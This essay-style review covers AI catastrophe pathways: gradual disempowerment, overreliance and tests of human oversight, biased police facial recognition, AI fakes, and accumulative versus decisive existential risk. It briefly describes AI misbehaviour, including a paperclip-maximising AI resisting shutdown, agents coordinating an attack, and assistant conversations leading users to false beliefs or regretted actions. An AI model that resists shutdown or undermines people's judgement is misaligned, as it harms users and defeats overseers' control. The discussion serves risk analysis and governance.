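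The condition helps show that once people are no longer needed economically, their protection has to come from either the serious damage a conflict would cause or law that binds even after they have lost their leverage. The paper accepts that such law would protect people. The condition applies less well to AI that wants nothing for itself. The other party to the bargain is then the company or state that owns the AI, and the question becomes whether its leaders still need or care about everybody else.

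### Would aligned AI protect people?

AI that does what people want could warn them if they were losing influence and help them keep it. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

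The disagreement is partly about whom the AI is aligned to, because AI that does what someone wants can still lead to very different outcomes. A tax office's AI may pursue the office's official targets perfectly and yet serve neither the public nor the minister, who approves whatever it recommends because nobody in the office can judge its recommendations. If the AI instead obeys the minister personally, the minister has gained power, and the danger looks more like a coup. If every citizen has an equally capable AI adviser, people are in a much better position than they are today.

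Competition is a harder problem for Davidson's view. An honest adviser might warn a government that it was becoming too dependent on AI companies, but that cutting back alone would let a rival state overtake it. The government would then understand the problem without being able to solve it by itself. Good advisers could help negotiate an agreement, as they could in an arms race, but they couldn't guarantee that the governments involved would sign it.

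Davidson is probably right that most versions of this scenario leave some humans in charge. Profits have to belong to someone, and it seems unlikely that every shareholder, minister and general would let go of control without one of them seizing it. This makes permanent disempowerment of everyone less likely, but most people could lose their influence either way.

### Unreliable agents

AI's mistakes should limit how much control people hand over to it. OpenAI's and Google's own figures suggest their agents can reliably finish only short tasks, so a ministry that gave them full control of its budget would soon regret it.

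Unreliability slows delegation to AI but does not limit it permanently. Organisations already use unreliable AI when it is cheap and someone checks the results. Checking gets harder as reliability improves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that more capable systems produce more convincing output, so their remaining errors are harder to spot. A clerk who finds a mistake in every tenth file will keep checking, but most people would stop if the rate were one in 5,000. They could then miss a serious mistake, such as one in a file about a dam.

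### How much do people already rely on AI?

AI use is growing quickly, but people can use AI without giving up control to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across its products in September 2026.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. The study used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or take actions they would not have chosen. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day.

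Some users had apparently come to harm already. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, people had taken actions that didn't fit their own values. Some had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

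The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. People also gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models on users' approval could unintentionally encourage the behaviour.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Different people may have started to send feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study is only indirectly connected to gradual disempowerment because it is about individuals, and someone who asks Claude to write every text message can still vote. Teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working without AI before AI replaces anyone completely.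 If those teams win contracts and elections while their members increasingly approve what the AI suggests, institutions could drift away from human values even if people still hold every job.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that gradual accounts leave out most of what societies do. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account, and a related scenario in which smaller harms accumulate, for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People form unions, parties and protest movements, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will soon make workers powerless could cause strikes or bans long before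 it comes true.

This is a strong objection to the idea that the decline would be smooth. Water shortages and mass unemployment would be highly visible, and the farmers in the example would have allies. But people have to resist while they still have leverage. A general strike works when the economy needs workers, and a mutiny works when the army needs soldiers. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He expects serious conflict, which could frighten a government into automating its police sooner. A slow loss of influence might therefore end in a sudden seizure of power.

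### When dependence becomes permanent

People depend on many things, including electricity and sewers, and are freer for it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence on AI need not disempower people either, provided they can still take back control.

Whether people can take back decisions they have handed to AI depends on how much harm the change would cause, which can grow unnoticed. Suppose a country's hospitals use AI to assign beds and staff. In the first year, experienced managers could take over again within a week. Ten years later, those managers have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the hospitals have so little spare capacity that patients would die if staff went back to planning by hand. The government is still allowed to switch the system off, but it no longer has a tolerable way to do so. If the same is true of food, power, courts and defence, a government that disliked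 the results could do little about them. Dependence also makes a sudden failure more dangerous, because fewer people could keep essential services going by hand.

### Which warning signs could people measure?

Nearly every sign of gradual disempowerment is also a sign that AI is working well. If officials accept almost everything an AI system recommends, they may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the recommendations may be good. Losing a skill is also ambiguous, and Sharma and colleagues note that people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS haven't lost any power that matters.

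Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of the economy that go to human labour and to AI, how much of culture AI produces, and how well people can still understand laws and policies without AI's help. These trends would show whether the conditions for disempowerment were developing. Tests of whether people can still step in are needed to tell whether the trends have a harmless explanation or a worrying one.

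| Sign | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | A test that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages are a shrinking part of people's income | People own more and choose to work less | They live on payments that others can stop | Check who can cut the payments, and whether courts or voters have ever reversed a cut |
| Officials accept 98% of AI recommendations | The recommendations are nearly always right | Nobody reads them | Plant known errors in the files and count how many officials catch |
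| A ministry no longer does a task by hand | The old skill has no further use | The ministry can't take the task back | Run the service without AI for a week |
| AI drafts most new laws | The laws are clearer and more consistent | Legislators don't understand them | Ask legislators, without AI, what a bill would change |

Planting errors for officials to catch is the cheapest of these tests and perhaps the most informative. If officials catch 90 of 100 errors one year and 40 two years later, their oversight has weakened, even if the AI has improved. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* argues that regulators need figures of this kind because they can't enforce a rule against overreliance without a way to detect it. A poor score would show that oversight was becoming harder to restore, but it wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent.

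Signs that someone is preparing a coup are less ambiguous than signs of a gradual loss of human influence, but much easier to hide. An auditor could ask how many people must approve a change to a military model's instructions, whether a company's chief executive can use its best model without leaving a record, and who checks the training data. One person with sole control of a powerful system is a danger whatever that person intends. However, the auditor would be questioning the people best placed to hide the answers.

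## How catastrophic pathways differ from bias and misinformation

Biased software and fake images already cause harm that investigators can measure and people can usually stop. These harms differ from catastrophic pathways in several ways, but an ordinary harm can also be a step towards a catastrophe.

### A biased search and a fake bridge

A system shows algorithmic bias when it systematically gives some groups of people worse results than others without good reason. British police photo searches are a well-measured case. Every force can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs, and the forces together run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

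The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested facial recognition software by searching for people who weren't in the database, so every match was wrong. At one setting, the software returned a wrong match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At a stricter setting, it made no wrong matches but missed 8% of the people who were in the database.

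A wrong facial recognition match endangers someone in the database who resembles the suspect. According to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in a city he had never visited after the software confused him with another man. They held him for almost ten hours. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force later wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias". The force could hardly have been more definite, because error rates can't show whether bias caused a particular arrest, and officers had also compared the pictures themselves.

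Police chiefs already had a partial remedy in a stricter setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs ordered this setting after learning of the bias in September 2024. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, though some of the lost matches would have been wrong. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says can run without significant bias.

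AI-generated misinformation is false text, sound or imagery made with AI. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture that appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread online. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the bridge was fine but 32 services were delayed. It describes the picture as only "suspected" to be AI-generated.

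A similar fake video in China caused public panic. The video was removed and police detained the person who made it, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge Collapse Causes Public Panic* (2026). Detention may deter hoaxers, but a government could use the same power against people who report real disasters.

### The comparison

| | Bias | Misinformation | Catastrophic pathway |
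|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Usually one person at a time, though the total can be large | From a few readers to a whole region | From dozens of deaths to all of humanity, depending on the threshold |
| Who is harmed | Mostly groups for whom the system works badly | People who believe the claim, and others affected by their reaction | Almost anyone, including people who never use AI |
| Reversibility | People can fix the system but can't give back lost time or liberty | A prompt correction often ends most of the harm | Mass deaths are permanent, and society might never recover |
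| Evidence | Measured error rates and identifiable victims | Recorded incidents | Tests and incidents for early steps, mainly argument for the last ones |
| Causal chain | Short: an error leads to a bad decision | Short: a false claim leads to a reaction | Usually long, with several barriers that must fail |
| Remedy | Test, adjust or replace the system, and compensate victims | Check, correct and remove the claim | Prevention, containment and preparation for recovery |

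The table describes typical cases, and the exceptions can be serious. For example, a person can die from acting on a false medical claim, and correcting the claim afterward does not reverse that harm.

The most important difference is that people can learn from repeated mistakes with bias and misinformation, while an existential catastrophe would allow no second attempt. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database and counted the errors. If a replacement also turns out to be biased, the police can change it again.

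### Why "near-term" is a poor label

The size of a harm is separate from its date, though people often call bias and misinformation "near-term" risks and catastrophes "long-term" ones. Some early steps of catastrophic pathways have already happened. OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company in July 2026, and AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research into making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Such research could also help with vaccines, so the request may have been innocent.

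"Near-term" is also misleading about bias, which can persist for years. British police have been able to search the national database by face since 2013, and the new software won't undo arrests already made.

A description of a harm is more informative if it states how large the harm would be and which steps towards it have occurred. For example, an engineered pandemic could be enormously harmful, and AI has shown some of the relevant abilities in tests, but nobody has used AI to cause one. This description gives governments a reason to act now without implying that a pandemic is imminent.

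### Three cases near the line

Suppose a fake video shows one country's troops shelling a border town, and the other country's army fires back before anyone checks whether the video is real. The video is ordinary misinformation, but it becomes part of a catastrophic pathway if the resulting war could kill millions. Chin would call the war a second-order effect.

The outcome depends largely on how long people have to check. Network Rail could stop its trains and send someone to look at the bridge, but an officer who believes that missiles will land in ten minutes doesn't have time to do the same. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. According to ABC News, they added that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions. Nobody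 can remove every fake video, so it is safer to ensure that no single report can trigger an attack.

A biased model used to choose military targets is harder to classify. Suppose an army's model wrongly identifies 0.04% of civilians in one ethnic group as enemy fighters and 4% in another, the same hundredfold gap the laboratory found between white and Asian people. If each group has a million civilians, the model misidentifies 400 people in the first and 40,000 in the second. In a police search, these errors would lead to questioning and some wrongful arrests. If the army attacked everyone the model identified, tens of thousands of civilians could die.

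The cause is still bias, but the harm is now enormous and permanent. The deaths might not meet California's definition of catastrophe, which requires a single incident, because they would be spread over thousands of strikes. They would also be far below Chin's threshold of several million. Harm below a catastrophe threshold is therefore not always minor. The army should measure the model's errors for each group, but it should also forbid attacks based only on the model's output, because even an unbiased model would make fatal mistakes.

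The last case is a model that makes many small errors across a very large number of users. Suppose it answers 20 million medical questions a day and gives fatally wrong advice once in every 10 million answers. It would kill two people a day, or 730 a year. This is a serious harm, but separate deaths don't add up to a collapse. Road traffic, for example, kills more than a million people a year without threatening civilisation.

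The danger is different if the errors affect one another. If hospitals, drug makers and wholesalers all use the same model to forecast demand, and it badly underestimates a winter epidemic, the hospitals order too little and the drug makers take the small orders as confirmation of the forecast. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this an error cascade, in which an error in one system's output grows as other systems build on it.

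### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses this kind of interaction to explain how ordinary harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, usually one caused by a superintelligent AI.

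| Premise | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | The AI reaches nearly every important system | Disruption spreads along particular links between systems |
| Development | Each gain makes the AI more powerful and harder to stop | Disruptions reinforce one another, and society becomes less able to correct them |
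| Final step | The AI's own actions cause the catastrophe | A triggering event tips the weakened society into collapse |

The classic example of a decisive pathway is an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible. It acquires computers because they help with the task, uses them to acquire more, and resists being switched off because that would stop it from making paper clips.

The first premise of the accumulative argument has the best support, since biased searches and fake bridge pictures are local disruptions from separate systems. The second has some support, because a fake picture can stop trains. The argument also depends on the third premise, which is the least certain.

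Suppose each failure in a society, such as a bank closing or a hospital losing power, causes *m* further failures on average. If *m* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average total of 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), failures, including the first. Suppose also that *m* starts at 0.45 and each of five lasting harms, such as distrust or unemployment, raises it by 0.1.

| Lasting harms | *m* | Total failures from one initial failure |
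|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| One | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| Two | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| Three | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| Four | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| Five | 0.95 | 20 |

The first harm adds little to the total damage, but the fifth, though identical, triples it from 6.7 to 20. A sixth would push *m* above 1, and each round of failures would then be larger than the last until something outside the formula stopped the growth. The numbers are invented, but they show how a society could tolerate several harms for years and then collapse after a shock it would once have survived. They also show why ordinary repairs matter, since removing any one of the five harms brings the total back down to 6.7.

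Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario is set in 2040. AI manipulation has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate on a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

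This is a weaker example of accumulation than it first appears. The triggering attack is so large that many people would call it a catastrophe by itself, and the background includes laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. The story is more convincing as an account of how distrust and unemployment could act as risk factors by stopping a society from recovering, which someone who expects a decisive catastrophe could also accept.

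The two hypotheses also call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she recommends a network of regulators, each watching its own sector and sharing data with the others. A bank regulator might notice that the same model had caused small errors at several lenders and warn the hospitals that also use it.

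### Objections to the accumulative view

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and rebuilt. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread around the world, but most economies recovered from it, so Kasirzadeh still has to show why the survivors of a collapse could never rebuild.

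It may also be impossible to track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is an advantage because it is realistic, and she proposes computer simulations and early warning signals. But she doesn't say how to set the threshold at which harms become dangerous. Until someone does, a quiet decade wouldn't count against the hypothesis, because the harms might still be building up.

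Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, leave out resistance. Her diagram allows for local recoveries, but she assumes that the overall trend is downward. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a public response to expected AI that is strong enough to redirect its development. He warns against too much confidence in such corrections, because we can only study societies that survived their past mistakes.

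Societies do correct harms like biased facial recognition, but sometimes too slowly to rely on when several harms arrive together. In the facial recognition case, the government commissioned a test, published the results and bought better software. In a separate case, Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that a force stopped using its live cameras. In the first case, however, police chiefs abandoned their initial correction within about a month because it was inconvenient. The data protection regulator's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the police and the Home Office.

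### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics have long argued that warnings about extinction distract from the people AI is already hurting. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such warnings a diversion by some of the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites an essay in which Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call for a focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday stories also encourage countries to race and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

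Others object to whose suffering gets attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on global AI policy, quotes the complaint that wealthy countries worry about future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It adds that the usual focus on immediate harms doesn't adequately describe the dangers to poorer countries either.

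*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the criticism as a formal argument. The first premise is that warnings about existential risk have four effects: they increase hype and investment, help executives dominate policy while arguing for self-regulation, let companies direct attention to the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harm.

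They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives were already influential in many industries, and they usually play down the dangers of their products. A company that exaggerated those dangers would also risk stricter regulation. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one harm wouldn't have to reduce attention to another.

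In this reply, Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that California's governor had signed bills on fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He has since signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. That doesn't show that the law displaced work on present harms, since a state can do both. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

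Some people still suspect companies' motives. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told ABC News that AI companies are tempted to make doomsday arguments because such arguments help with recruitment. He may be right, but a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it. The evidence for each pathway has to be judged separately from the interests of whoever describes it.

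Much of the conflict disappears on the accumulative view, because reducing present harms also makes catastrophe less likely. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses this reasoning to argue that safety researchers should pay more attention to jobs and inequality. But if every social problem can contribute to a collapse, the argument gives little help in choosing among them.

Some safeguards address both catastrophic risks and harms like bias. Independent tests with published results would help people like Choudhury and help outsiders check how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. But screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing to prevent wrongful arrests, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing bias from training data might not reduce existential risk. So whether the two causes compete depends on which safeguard someone wants to fund.

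### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risks from AI distract the public from its immediate risks. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

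Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group in the third experiment, people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The second experiment gave some evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. People who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the result may have been due to chance.

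These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated coverage. They also can't show what happens to funding or law. A person can be very worried about every risk at once, but a regulator with 20 inspectors has to decide where to send them. If it moves five from police software to frontier models, present harms get less attention even if public concern hasn't changed. Hoes made a modest claim when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

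Newer research suggests that warnings about extinction may be too weak to draw much attention away from other AI harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Donors and officials may respond differently, though.

There is little evidence on whether concern about catastrophic risk has diverted money from AI ethics. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew. Their funding did not collapse, but they might have received more without the competition. A better test would follow particular donors, regulators and legislatures over several years to see what, if anything, they cut when they began to spend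 on catastrophic risk. In the facial recognition case, at least, the police documents attribute the delay to forces wanting more leads, not to concern about catastrophic risk.
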